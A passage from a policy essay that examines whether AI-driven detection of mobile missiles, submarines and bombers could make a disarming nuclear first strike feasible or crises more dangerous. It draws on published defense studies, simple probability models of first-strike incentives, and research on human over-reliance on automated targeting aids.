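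Wright and Fetter make an exception for weapons that pass as ordinary satellites until they leave orbit. These might give only a few minutes' warning, and as few as five warheads, or ten to allow for failures, could strike the main US command centers and the leaders in them. This supports Pimpale's claim that such an attack could disrupt a launch order, but it doesn't show that the attacker could disarm the United States, because the submarines and most of the silos would be untouched. Wright and Fetter find it extremely difficult to imagine an attack that destroys a large fraction of US nuclear forces. Pimpale expects that a strike on the leadership would only delay retaliation, by perhaps 10 minutes.

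An opponent's response is the most uncertain part. Pimpale suspects leaders would probably wait for at least one nuclear explosion before launching everything. That may be true of the United States, where a White House official described such a policy in 1997, but China seems to be moving toward launching sooner. Richter and Tom report that the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military text, calls for a rapid response capability and for keeping land-based missiles on high alert.

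### Preparations an opponent could see

The attack would take months to prepare, and Pimpale considers coordination the biggest uncertainty in beating launch on warning. Submarines would have to gather unnoticed near the opponent's coast, and crews might have to ready most of the bomber force. If anything leaked, the opponent would probably send out its launchers and submarines, and the attacker would again have to complete every step in the chain.

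Secrecy becomes less likely the longer the preparations last. If an opponent had a 5 percent chance each month of discovering the plan, the attacker would have a 54 percent chance of keeping it secret for a year but only a 9 percent chance over four years.

Pimpale estimates that missile defense would take three to five years to build and accepts that nobody could disguise it. This is the most serious problem with the combined plan. The attacker needs missile defense because some weapons will survive, but building it gives the opponent years of notice and a strong reason to stop keeping its launchers in garrisons. Multiplying the chance of surprise by the chance of a working defense, as if the two were independent, would therefore overestimate the plan's chance of success.

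Pimpale answers that the country with better AI could respond to each countermeasure before the other side could produce the next. It might also hide some of the work, for example by adding radar to a communications satellite network. That speed would help in a contest between complex systems, but many of the defender's best responses are simple.

### Cheap nets and cheap satellites

A defender could hide a mobile launcher from radar satellites by covering a remote road with a tunnel of metal mesh fine enough to block the signal, then adding opaque fabric to block cameras. Pimpale estimates that this would take a few months, compared with two to four years for an attacker to build a network that could find submarines. The attacker could respond with satellites that detect engine exhaust drifting through the mesh, and the defender could then seal the tunnel.

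Each round costs the defender money. Pimpale argues that the launchers would end up in something like the fixed shelters that the United States considered for its MX missile and abandoned in the 1980s. That would be a loss, since mobile missiles are attractive partly because they can use ordinary roads. But as Pimpale concedes, many of the launchers would probably survive. The attacker would also have to use warheads on long stretches of empty tunnel.

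The expected savings from AI are also uncertain. Pimpale cites the accounts of two US launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales. If AI made all of that work free, 31 to 51 percent of the cost would remain, so spending would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require much cheaper parts and production.

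Pimpale gives some evidence that parts could become cheaper. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure its orientation, can cost more than $100,000, even though its physical components may cost only a few thousand. But Pimpale considers mass production the largest technical uncertainty, because much of the knowledge it requires has not been written down.

Missile defense shows why a lower price might not be enough. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. Suppose 30 warheads survive a first strike, about as many as in the CSIS estimate for China. For a 95 percent chance of stopping them all, the defender would need about eight interceptors per warhead, or 240 in total, if misses were independent. At Pimpale's current price of about $70 million each, 240 interceptors would cost roughly $17 billion,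 which a superpower could already afford.

If each warhead traveled with ten decoys that the interceptors could not distinguish from it, the defender would need 2,640 interceptors. These would cost about $185 billion at the current price, or $8 billion at the $3 million each that Pimpale thinks AI might make possible. AI could therefore matter a lot, but only if the misses were independent. A countermeasure that made one interceptor miss would probably make all eight miss. Wright and Fetter write that any country able to build a long-range missile and a nuclear warhead can also develop countermeasures to this kind of defense.

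Pimpale proposes using lasers to identify the real warheads, and using orbiting interceptors to hit missiles before they release any decoys. About 100,000 interceptors might cost $20 billion, or $200,000 each. Only those near the launch could reach a missile in time, so a submarine that fired ten or more missiles in quick succession could exhaust them.

### The limiting step for each target

A surprise attack and a crisis attack face different obstacles, and some of those obstacles are much better understood than others.

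| Target | Limiting step | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Silo | Hitting it before the missile launches | Good on accuracy and reliability, from flight tests; poor on whether leaders would launch in time |
| Launcher in its garrison | Striking before it leaves | Good on the garrison's location; poor on whether preparations would stay secret |
| Dispersed launcher | Keeping an unbroken track; classification if the launcher is well disguised | Fair on sensor limits; wartime results only against weaker opponents without nuclear weapons |
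| Submarine at sea | Finding it and staying in contact | Good on the physics of most sensors; poor on current noise levels and tracking, which navies keep secret |
| Bomber | Striking before it scatters or takes off | Good for parked aircraft, from Ukraine's 2025 attack; poor for aircraft that have scattered |

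## Does better detection make a first strike more likely?

A strike that would probably fail can still make a crisis more dangerous if one leader thinks it would succeed, or fears that the other leader thinks so. The main argument that detection software makes nuclear war more likely has four steps:

1. Automated detection makes hidden nuclear forces findable.
2. Leaders on one or both sides come to believe this.
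3. That belief rewards a state for striking first, dispersing its forces early or launching on warning.
4. Crises therefore become more dangerous.

Lieber and Press put most weight on the technology. In their Belfer Center brief, they count AI among the advances that add to the effects of better accuracy and sensing. They warn that US counterforce could set off arms races and lead opponents to deploy their weapons in dangerous ways. They still want the United States to strengthen its counterforce capability, because they think arms racing is nearly inevitable and the capability could deter a war or limit its damage.

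*Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (Press, 2023) distinguishes two dangers of vulnerable forces. An opponent may be tempted to try a disarming strike during a crisis or a war. The fear of such a strike also causes arms races, higher alert levels and mistrust, even if nobody is planning one.

Other writers put more weight on what states believe about AI. James Johnson (not Loss's co-author) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that AI's effect on stability will probably depend as much on what states think it can do as on what it can do. A state that thinks it must use its weapons or lose them may adopt launch on warning, or even strike first. Bracken compares this with the 1980s, when the United States combined more accurate missiles, submarine hunting and plans for missile defense. He says the resulting theoretical first-strike capability led to paranoia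 and dangerous nuclear practices in Moscow.

Pimpale (June 2026) expects major powers to enlarge their arsenals and rely more on launch on warning as soon as they believe AI may weaken their deterrents, before anyone has built systems that can do so. Christopher Stone, a former Pentagon space official, says in the essay collection *Defense Dossier* (Schneider, Sokolski and colleagues, June 2026) that belief in a first-strike advantage can be destabilizing even if it is only partly accurate.

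### AI for the side that hides

The claim that hidden forces are becoming findable is the easiest to dispute. *The End of MAD* (Glaser, 2025) introduces a set of articles on small satellites, machine learning, cyber weapons and quantum technologies, and concludes that US prospects of limiting the damage from retaliation are "poor and declining".

Edward Geist doubts that more data will solve the attacker's problem. Lin (2025) explains one reason in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*. Some of the data will be wrong, and an opponent will have planted some of it. Analysts then need a theory of which data to ignore, but they cannot get it from the same doubtful data.

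The second reason is computational complexity, which is how fast the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. Suppose one satellite photographs 20 identical vehicles entering a forest, and another photographs 20 leaving it an hour later. There are about 2.4 quintillion ways to pair them (20 × 19 × 18 and so on). With two sets of sightings, a computer can efficiently find the most plausible pairing without trying them all. But for matching three or more sets together, mathematicians know of no efficient method that always works.

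Lin notes that this argument applies only to the worst possible case, which an attacker may never face, and that approximate answers often take far less computing. But approximation helps less in a disarming strike than in most battles, because a method that correctly locates 95 of 100 launchers still misses five. Lack of information is also a more serious problem than lack of computing power, because even the best pairing is a guess if the 20 vehicles really look identical.

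AI can also make the attacker's information worse. Lin reports Geist's view that AI would be most useful to the defender, which knows its own forces and can simulate attacks on them to see which countermeasures work. The attacker has to plan without knowing those countermeasures. Bracken expects states to use AI to generate false images, voices and radio intercepts that misrepresent the location and readiness of their missiles.

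Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist's idea of AI as a "fog of war machine" with the argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that a rival's progress toward superintelligent AI could open windows of opportunity for a disarming preventive strike.

Press accepts that early algorithms were easy to fool but thinks the advantage is moving to the side searching for submarines and launchers. Machine learning is good at finding faint patterns in noise, and it improves as that side collects more data on its targets. Press adds that even skeptics concede that the operators of nuclear forces will be less confident that their forces would survive.

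That concession matters more in a crisis than the dispute about who is winning. Deception could save most of a state's launchers and still not reassure its leaders, because they cannot test their decoys against the attacker's real software. So the rest of the argument can hold even if hidden forces remain hard to find.

### What would convince a leader?

In a November 2025 podcast interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked whether the president would believe a report that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 percent certainty. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment added that nobody can rehearse a strike on every submarine, or test malware on the opponent's real command network without seeming to begin an attack.

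An attacker can rehearse parts of the strike. Press describes how the United States studied Soviet patrol areas, placed sensors at narrow passages and practiced following submarines. A president could also ask for a spot check of the detection software. Suppose a spy has reported the positions of 20 launchers and the software found all 20. Its true detection probability could still plausibly be as low as 86 percent, and it would then miss about 14 of every 100 launchers. It may also do worse on the other launchers, since those a spy can find may be easier to detect.

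The president would also need to know how many launchers exist. In April 2026, after weeks of flights over Iran, US and Israeli officials' estimates of how many launchers it had left differed by more than 100.

A defender needs much less evidence to fear a first strike than an attacker needs to launch one. During parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine, and Press writes that Soviet leaders often did not know the state of the naval balance. New technology can turn a country's safest weapons into its most vulnerable ones without any visible sign. Johnson suggests that if the United States programmed underwater drones to threaten only China's attack submarines, Chinese commanders might still fear for their few missile submarines.

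The belief that hidden forces can be found is therefore more likely to frighten a defender than to persuade an attacker to strike, unless the attacker is also afraid. A president who has no reason to expect war can demand near-certainty before striking, but one who thinks missiles may arrive within days may settle for much weaker evidence.

### Does a small chance of retaliation deter?

Many deterrence theorists, including McGeorge Bundy and Kenneth Waltz, have thought that even a vulnerable arsenal deters. As Press summarizes their reasoning, most rational leaders will not attack if there is even a small probability of terrible retaliation. If they are right, raising an attacker's chance of complete success from 1 percent to 50 percent would do little to make a strike more likely, because a 50 percent chance of losing cities is still unacceptable.

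China's history gives this view some support. China relied for decades on a small, vulnerable force, and no one attacked it, though this may only mean that no one wanted to attack badly enough to test the force. Almost all other nuclear-armed states have rejected this approach for their own arsenals, according to Press, and China is now abandoning it too. In a 1995 article cited by Horowitz and colleagues, the political scientist Dan Reiter found that preemptive wars, in which a state attacks because it expects to be attacked, almost never happen. Very few of the crises he studied involved two nuclear-armed states.

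Pessimists reply that deterrence has to work on enraged or desperate leaders as well as calm ones. Their best argument, though, applies even to rational leaders. A leader who expects a nuclear attack compares the retaliation that would follow a first strike with the attack that may come anyway, and losing two cities is better than losing 40. Glaser notes that Cold War analysts thought all-out nuclear war was most likely to start this way, with one country striking another's nuclear forces to protect itself because it believed the other was preparing a large attack.

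### Two states with 100 weapons each

Suppose states A and B each have 100 nuclear weapons, and A's leader wants only to reduce the harm to A. If A strikes first, the weapons that B has left hit A. If A waits and B strikes, all 100 hit A. If A waits and B does not strike, none do. A then has an incentive to strike first if:

chance that B will strike > harm from B's surviving weapons / harm from all 100

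The right-hand side is the break-even chance, which depends on how harm grows with the number of weapons. In the middle column of the table, every weapon is equally harmful. In the last column, harm grows with the square root of the number of weapons, so one weapon does a tenth as much harm as 100. The second assumption is more realistic because the first few weapons would hit the largest cities.

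| B's weapons that survive A's strike | Break-even chance, equal harm | Break-even chance, first weapons do most harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 71% |
| 20 | 20% | 45% |
| 5 | 5% | 22% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% |

Better detection moves A to a lower row of the table. If it cuts the survivors from 50 to 5, a leader who thinks there is a 30 percent chance of being attacked goes from having a strong reason to wait to having a reason to strike.

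In calm times, the optimists are right even if A's software is excellent. Under the last column's assumption, if A's leader puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000, waiting is better as long as there is more than a 1 percent chance that at least one weapon survives. No plausible improvement in detection would make a leader 99 percent sure that no weapon would survive. Fear of attack alone therefore gives A no reason to strike first in calm times, although A might have other motives, such as conquest.

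The kind of uncertainty also matters. Suppose A's strike has a 95 percent chance of destroying everything and a 5 percent chance of failing completely, for example because all the weapons share one disguise. On average, five weapons survive, but the break-even chance falls from 22 percent to 5. A frightened leader may prefer a small risk of total failure to the certain loss of a few cities. A state that relies on keeping its opponent uncertain may therefore be less safe than it thinks.

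The next table follows one crisis, again assuming that the first weapons do the most harm.

| Situation | A's estimate that B will strike | B's weapons that would survive | Break-even chance | A's incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crisis begins | 10% | 5 | 22% | Wait |
| A sees B's launchers preparing to leave their garrisons | 30% | 5 | 22% | Strike |
| The launchers have dispersed | 30% | 50 | 71% | Wait |
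| They have dispersed, but A can find many of them | 30% | 20 | 45% | Wait |
| They have dispersed, but A can find almost all of them | 30% | 5 | 22% | Strike |

The dangerous period is the few hours between the first signs that launchers are dispersing and the end of the dispersal. Software can spot those signs fairly easily, but tracking the dispersed launchers changes A's incentive to strike first only if A can track nearly all of them.

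Bracken calls full dispersal an extraordinary and dangerous threshold, and says no country has ever crossed it. It could provoke a preemptive attack or lead other countries to raise their alert levels. A government might still order it to signal resolve, because the danger puts pressure on the other side. Bracken's warning fits the second row, but the third row shows why B would want to disperse anyway.

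B's leader can make the same calculation. If B knows that A has seen the preparations, B has more reason to expect an attack, and so more reason to strike first. Each side's fear can increase the other's, even if both began the crisis hoping to avoid war.

The example leaves out many things, including any concern A's leader may have for the millions who would die in B and any hope that a phone call will end the crisis. Either would raise the break-even chance. A real leader would also have no measured frequency to base a figure such as 30 percent on.

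### How states can make their forces safer

Bracken expects most states to respond to better tracking by building more missiles. In the example, this helps B less than it seems. If B doubles its force to 200 and A can still destroy 95 percent, ten weapons survive instead of five. But an attack by B would also be twice as large, so A's break-even chance stays at 22 percent if harm keeps growing in the same way. It rises to 32 percent only if 100 weapons would already have destroyed everything A values. Extra launchers help more if A doesn't have enough warheads to target them all.

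The extra weapons also threaten A's own forces, and A may respond by adding more of its own. In *Defense Dossier*, Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official, argues that the Chinese buildup has increased the number of warheads the United States needs. He wants the United States to load more warheads onto existing missiles and bombers, which could roughly double the deployed number in a few years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2020 that increasing the number to the 3,500 warheads once allowed under the START II treaty would cost the Pentagon about $100 million. Adding warheads may be much cheaper for the United States than adding silos is for China, so such an arms race could favor the attacker.

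Mobility and concealment are better because they help more of B's launchers survive without increasing what B can do to A. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention netting over roads, decoys and faster launchers, none of which requires advanced AI. But moving nuclear weapons around the country exposes them to accidents and theft. If B regularly kept some launchers away from their garrisons, it would have fewer to send out in a crisis, when sending them out looks most like preparation for war. B could also blind A's satellites, but A might take that for the start of an attack.

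Raising the alert level is the quickest response, because a government can order it without building anything. Launch on warning saves more weapons, but it risks a launch on a false alarm. It can also make A think B is more likely to fire, which partly cancels the benefit of saving more weapons.

A state can instead make sure that retaliation does not depend on its leaders surviving. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which commanders open if they conclude that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letters make a strike on London less useful and let the prime minister wait for better information. The Soviet Perimeter system has a similar purpose. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to trigger retaliation automatically if it classified the leadership as destroyed. But an error in that system could start a war, whereas a British commander has time to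 check.

Pimpale discusses hindering the leading country's AI development by disrupting its supply chains, corrupting its training data or sabotaging its training runs. Such attacks would have to come early, before the lead became overwhelming and while the danger was still only a possibility. Pimpale warns that the most extreme attacks, such as bombing data centers, would probably start wars.

A treaty could limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, but Pimpale sees little reason for the leading country to sign if only its rival would gain. Lieber and Press warn that cutting only nuclear weapons could make matters worse. Equal cuts used to remove weapons as well as targets, because only nuclear warheads could destroy silos. If conventional missiles and drones can now help destroy them, the same cuts remove targets but leave many of the weapons in place.

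Press thinks states can protect their forces without adopting launch on warning or greatly expanding their arsenals. Press recommends a mix of weapons, some mobile and others in hardened shelters. An attacker would then have to solve several problems at once, and a long hunt for mobile launchers would warn the crews of the other weapons. Leaders who trust such a force would also have less need to assume the worst when a warning is ambiguous. For a country with a limited budget, Press suggests mobile missiles, nuclear cruise missiles on attack submarines, and bombs in vaults under aircraft shelters, with extra shelters so the aircraft can move around.

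Building a second kind of nuclear force is the most convincing of the proposals because it does not depend on predicting which technology will improve fastest. But it takes too long to do during a crisis, when a frightened government can order launch on warning the same evening.

### What China's buildup shows

China is the main test of whether fear of detection already influences a major power. According to Schneider's summary of Pentagon reports, China had more than 600 warheads in 2024 and is projected to have more than 1,000 in 2030 and 1,500 by 2035. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) expected the number of warheads China could deliver to double from about 350 to 700 within a few years.

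Bracken suggested in 2020 that the growth US intelligence was forecasting in China's nuclear arsenal might reflect Chinese awareness of how effective AI-directed search could become. Press offers the broader explanation that China moved toward an assured ability to retaliate as it became more powerful and more active abroad. A government could want that ability because of US missile defenses or more accurate missiles, even if it thought its launchers were well hidden.

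China's decision to build silos is ambiguous evidence of whether it fears for its mobile launchers. That fear could explain the silos, because they add targets and can fire quickly on warning, but so could a desire for a larger force for status or bargaining. Silos are also the easiest launchers to find, so they are an odd choice for a government worried mainly about detection, unless it plans to launch before the incoming warheads land. China's work on an early warning counterstrike suggests that it may plan to do this.

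China's peacetime practice suggests that its leaders do not think a surprise attack is likely. China still keeps most of its mobile launchers in garrison, where, by the CSIS estimate, very few would survive such an attack. If its leaders thought one likely, they would probably keep more launchers in the field despite the political and safety drawbacks. They seem to worry more about surviving a war that follows a crisis than about an attack without warning.

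Chinese writings are better evidence of what military analysts study than of what leaders fear. Johnson reports a large volume of open Chinese research on using machine learning to control hypersonic weapons, which can maneuver and fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Chinese analysts broadly agree with Western ones that such weapons are destabilizing because they speed up war. This shows that the analysts know the theory, but not whether Chinese leaders believe US software can find their launchers, or what they would do if they did. Johnson says that testing whether underwater drones would alarm Beijing requires a better understanding of how China thinks about its nuclear and conventional forces.

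### When surveillance reassures

Better detection can also make crises less dangerous by showing a state that its opponent is doing nothing unusual. In 1960, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In September 1961, satellite photographs helped US intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, which removed one reason for fear.

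Under the new estimate, an attacker would also have few targets to hit. During that month's Berlin crisis, the White House aide Carl Kaysen circulated a study of a limited surprise attack on Soviet nuclear forces. President Kennedy did not order an attack, despite an enormous US advantage. His decision gives some support to the view that even a few surviving weapons can deter an attack.

Horowitz and colleagues argue that automation, if used well, can process information faster and give leaders more time in a crisis. Johnson thinks better early warning might make China more confident that its forces would survive, but could also cause alarm by showing an incoming weapon before anyone knew its target or whether it was nuclear.

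The two-state example can show both effects. Suppose A's leader begins a crisis thinking there is a 10 percent chance that B will attack. A's satellites would detect 80 percent of real attack preparations, and they would falsely report preparations in 5 percent of crises in which B was not preparing to attack.

| What A's satellites report | How often | A's new estimate that B will attack |
|---|---|---|
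| No preparations | 87.5% of crises | 2% |
| Preparations | 12.5% of crises | 64% |

Better surveillance can make the average crisis calmer while making a few much more dangerous. In seven crises out of eight, it lowers A's estimate of the chance that B will attack, but in the eighth it raises that estimate far above 22 percent, the point at which striking first looks better to A if B's launchers are still in their garrisons. More than a third of these alarms are false.

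Reassurance also requires different surveillance from a disarming strike. To see that no attack is coming, A has to watch airfields, ports and garrisons, and pictures a few hours old may be good enough. To disarm B, A needs continuous tracks of individual launchers. A state could in principle build a system for reassurance without building one for a disarming strike, but its opponent would have trouble confirming that from the ground, because the same radar satellites can contribute to both.

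How A interprets the pictures may matter more than how sharp they are. The 5 percent figure assumes that B rarely moves its forces unless it plans to attack. But B might also disperse its launchers out of fear, perhaps in half of the crises when it plans no attack. The same sighting would then raise A's estimate of the chance of attack only from 10 percent to 15 percent, still below the 22 percent threshold. A leader who forgot how often fear causes dispersal would estimate a 64 percent chance from the same pictures.

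## What errors and false confidence do in a crisis

A leader can misjudge the detection software as badly as they can misjudge the opponent. One view is that unreliable software deters an attack in a crisis, because no government would risk its cities on a target list it cannot trust. Loss and Johnson's argument that image recognition can never guarantee finding every target supports this view. The opposite view is that unreliable software makes an attack more likely, because it can look reliable until a launcher it missed fires a missile.

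Which view is right depends on whether the leader knows how unreliable the software is. In the two-state example, B has 100 weapons, the first few would do the most harm, and A's leader sees a 30 percent chance that B will attack. The leader then gains from striking first only if fewer than nine of B's weapons survive.

| Real success rate | Rate the leader hears | Survivors the leader expects | Actual survivors | Leader's choice |
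|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 30 | 30 | Wait |
| 70% | 98% | 2 | 30 | Strike |
| 98% | 98% | 2 | 2 | Strike |
| 98% | 70% | 30 | 2 | Wait |

A leader who knows that the success rate is only 70 percent waits, but one who is wrongly told it is 98 percent strikes, and 30 weapons survive to hit A instead of the expected two. Good calibration therefore prevents attacks based on a mistake about the software, but it does not restrain a frightened leader whose software really does succeed 98 percent of the time.

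### Why overestimates reach the leader

Even honest estimates can mislead a leader who acts only on the favorable ones. Suppose the true success rate of a strike is 80 percent, and five teams independently estimate it, each typically missing by about 10 points in either direction. On average, the highest of the five estimates will be above 90 percent. If officials who favor a strike show the leader only that estimate, the leader gets an overestimate even though no team lied. Nobody discovers the underestimates, because they don't lead to war.

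Caveats can also get lost. An analyst might write that the software finds 95 percent of launchers unless the opponent has a new type of netting. If a summary for the president keeps the number and drops the condition, the number looks like a measurement even though it depends on a guess about the opponent.

A weakness is less dangerous when testers have measured it. According to Pentagon data cited by Military Times, Project Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. A planner who knows this can wait for clear skies or distrust the target list. Users of the Air Force program had no such warning, because it reported 90 percent confidence while it was mostly wrong.

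Reviewing the flagged vehicles does not reveal the launchers that the software missed, but the attacker can try to estimate their number with a method biologists use to count fish. If two sensors search independently, the overlap between their lists indicates the total:

estimated total = (launchers on the first list × launchers on the second list) / launchers on both lists

Suppose an opponent has 100 launchers, 20 of them in tunnels that neither the attacker's camera nor its radar can see into. Each sensor finds 64 of the other 80, and 51 launchers appear on both lists. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated total of about 80 (64 × 64 / 51). The attacker has found 77 different launchers and concludes that it is missing three, when it is missing 23. The method works only if a launcher hidden from one sensor is no more likely than any other to be hidden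 from the second.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) relays a report that in July the US commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Washington that the list of designated targets "had been mostly exhausted". Two months earlier, US intelligence had estimated that Iran still had about 70 percent of its mobile launchers. The list covered many kinds of target, so both statements can be true, but they suggest that an attacker can run out of known targets long before the opponent runs out of launchers. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told Newsweek that leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with military victory.

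### The view from the threatened state

State B, whose launchers are at risk, cannot inspect the software of the attacker, state A. If A announced that its software misses a third of B's launchers, B would have little reason to believe it, because A would have reason to say the same if it were planning an attack. A could show B the test results, but they would reveal which hiding places work. Even a convincing demonstration would cover only the current version, and A could install a better one the next day.

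B's planners may therefore prepare for the possibility that the software works, even if they think it probably doesn't. Suppose they put the chance that it works at 10 percent. Two of their launchers would survive a strike if it works, and 60 would if it doesn't. The average is about 54, but a government that planned for the average would be accepting a 1-in-10 chance that it could be almost completely disarmed.

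Suppose B responds by adopting launch on warning, and this adds a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of launching on a false alarm. Over 20 years, the added risk is about 2 percent. That risk would exist even if A's software never found a launcher and A never intended to use it.

States do not always plan for the worst, partly because every precaution has drawbacks. China, for example, usually keeps most of its mobile launchers in garrison. States probably give the worst case more weight in a crisis, when an attack seems possible and the drawbacks of a higher alert level are small compared with losing the whole force.

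### When watching looks like preparing to attack

An attacker that doubts its software can send more sensors and move them closer. This is a sensible way to reduce errors, but the opponent may see it as the last step before a strike. The less reliable the software is at long range, the more intrusive the attacker has to be to make up for it.

*Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a CSIS report by Hersman, Younis and colleagues, describes several ways surveillance could start a conflict. The country under surveillance may treat an intrusion into its territory as an act of war, whatever its purpose. It may mistake general monitoring for targeting, or react because a sensor has come close to its nuclear forces. If it discovers a secret operation, it may not know what damage to expect. Monitoring that began for defensive reasons may also reveal a chance to strike first, and the other side may assume this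 was always the aim.

The main example is North Korea. If its leaders knew or suspected that the United States could track and destroy their mobile missiles, they might see any US surveillance aircraft in their airspace as a threat to those missiles, whatever its mission. That could push them to use their weapons before losing them.

Drones may make such incidents more likely. A government risks no pilot by sending one, and for the same reason the other side may see shooting it down as a small step. In June 2019 Iran shot down a US Global Hawk surveillance drone. The United States reportedly planned strikes on Iranian military sites in response, and the president called them off at the last minute.

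Cyber operations are even harder to interpret, because spying on a network and attacking it involve very similar techniques. An intruder looking for launcher positions could later add code that disables the network. Satellites are less intrusive, but actions against them could also be misread. Hersman and colleagues note that US early warning satellites now also support conventional operations. Some Chinese experts have argued for acting against these satellites in a conventional war, and Washington might mistake that for an attempt to blind it before a nuclear attack.

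How alarming a drone flight is depends partly on how unusual it is. Suppose B thinks there is a 10 percent chance that A is planning an attack, and that A would send drones near B's garrisons in 90 percent of crises when it was planning one. If A also sends them in 60 percent of crises when it wasn't, seeing one raises B's estimate only to 14 percent. If that figure is 10 percent instead of 60, B's estimate rises to 50 percent. Regular, openly announced flights are therefore less frightening than a sudden surge, but they also give A better targeting data, so B may still object to them.

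Hersman and colleagues suggest that governments need to think carefully about whether to monitor openly or in secret, and what to say about it, if monitoring is to calm a crisis rather than worsen it.

### A launcher with the wrong label

Even when software correctly recognizes a missile launcher, its user can make a dangerous mistake about whether the weapon is nuclear, because many missiles and aircraft can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. *Is It a Nuke?* (Acton, 2020) examines what happens when one state makes this mistake about another's weapons. Acton calls mistaking a conventional weapon for a nuclear one a false positive, and mistaking a nuclear weapon for a conventional one a false negative.

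Acton argues that mistakes before launch could be more dangerous than mistakes after launch, the focus of most debate. Mistakes before launch can last much longer, so governments have time to act on them. False negatives can increase the risk of escalation only before launch. Mistakes before launch could also mislead any state, whereas when Acton wrote, only the United States and Russia could respond with nuclear weapons before an incoming warhead exploded. China now seems to be acquiring the same ability, which makes mistakes after launch a wider problem too.

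In past crises, the United States has both overlooked nuclear weapons and wrongly believed they were present. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent about 80 coastal defense cruise missiles to Cuba with nuclear warheads. US intelligence saw the missiles but judged them to be conventional, so military planners seriously underestimated the defense an invasion would face. During the same crisis, US leaders assumed, with little direct evidence, that two types of Soviet aircraft in Cuba were nuclear-armed. In the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the United States wrongly believed that Soviet nuclear warheads were on their way to Egypt. That belief contributed to a US nuclear alert, which may have led the Soviet Union to begin its own.

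More detailed images may not show whether a missile is nuclear, since the warhead is inside it. Software might use other clues, such as the launcher's home base or the guards around it. Acton notes that China appears to keep its nuclear and conventional missile brigades apart but that their deployment areas may overlap. A launcher's base could therefore identify its warhead only if the attacker had tracked the launcher continuously since it left. If developers train the software on analysts' labels, it will learn the analysts' mistakes. In 1962, for example, analysts mistook nuclear cruise missiles in Cuba for conventional ones, and software trained on their labels would have done the same.

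| Error | Effect before anyone strikes | Effect if a strike goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker misses a launcher | A disarming strike looks easier than it is | The launcher survives and can fire |
| The attacker takes a truck for a launcher | The opponent's force looks larger, or seems to be dispersing | A weapon hits the truck and whoever is nearby |
| The attacker takes a conventional missile for a nuclear one | An ordinary movement looks like a nuclear threat | The attacker uses a weapon on a missile that could not have retaliated with a nuclear warhead |
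| The attacker takes a nuclear missile for a conventional one | A nuclear signal goes unnoticed, and the sender may make a stronger one | A conventional strike destroys nuclear weapons by accident, or a nuclear strike leaves them off its list |

In a disarming strike, missed launchers do the most damage to the attacker. Trucks mistaken for launchers waste weapons, but they can also restrain a leader by making the opponent's force look too large to destroy. In a conventional war, mistaking a nuclear missile for a conventional one may be the worst error, because it can matter even if neither side wants a nuclear war. Acton warns that the United States might feel pressure to attack missiles it believed were conventional before the opponent could fire them. If some were nuclear, the opponent would see the attack as the start of a campaign to disarm it.

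### People who check the software

Human review is the usual safeguard against software errors, but people often follow automated advice even when they have the means to see that it is wrong. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in a 1999 experiment. Students watched gauges in a simulated flight task and had to respond to certain events. Some had a computer aid that was highly reliable but sometimes failed to report an event or recommended the wrong action.

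When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid on the same events. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and the students had learned that the gauges were always right.

In later experiments, the same researchers found that holding people accountable for their accuracy reduced these errors, but adding a second crew member did not. This is evidence against the idea that a target list is much safer when two people sign it instead of one.

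Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published a test closer to targeting in 2024. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were more likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course for officers could therefore make over-reliance worse.

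Neither experiment used trained analysts or real weapons, so the percentages do not apply directly to a military headquarters, but they do indicate how much of the benefit of human review could be lost. In the earlier example with a million trucks, software flagged 90 launchers and 100 trucks. If reviewers accepted the wrong flags as often as the students followed wrong advice, 65 trucks would stay on the list, and precision would rise only from 47 to 58 percent. Reviewers who rejected 90 of the 100 trucks and kept every launcher would raise it to 90 percent.

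The time available to review each target depends on the number of reviewers as well as the pace of the strikes. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war, or one every 86 seconds. If 20 people were reviewing targets at all times, each target could have had about 29 minutes of one person's attention. Nobody has published the real number of reviewers. O'Connor quotes Feldstein's judgment that the time operators have to check a target is "exceedingly small".

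Mobile launchers leave even less time, because they can move after they are located. Twenty analysts with five minutes to check 190 flagged vehicles would have about half a minute for each. A leader with five minutes to approve a list of 100 launchers would have three seconds per launcher, so the leader would in effect be deciding whether to trust the people and software that produced the list.

People also make mistakes when their machines are working correctly. In 1988 the crew of the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer system recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them. People would still make errors under pressure if the software were removed.

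### The school in Minab

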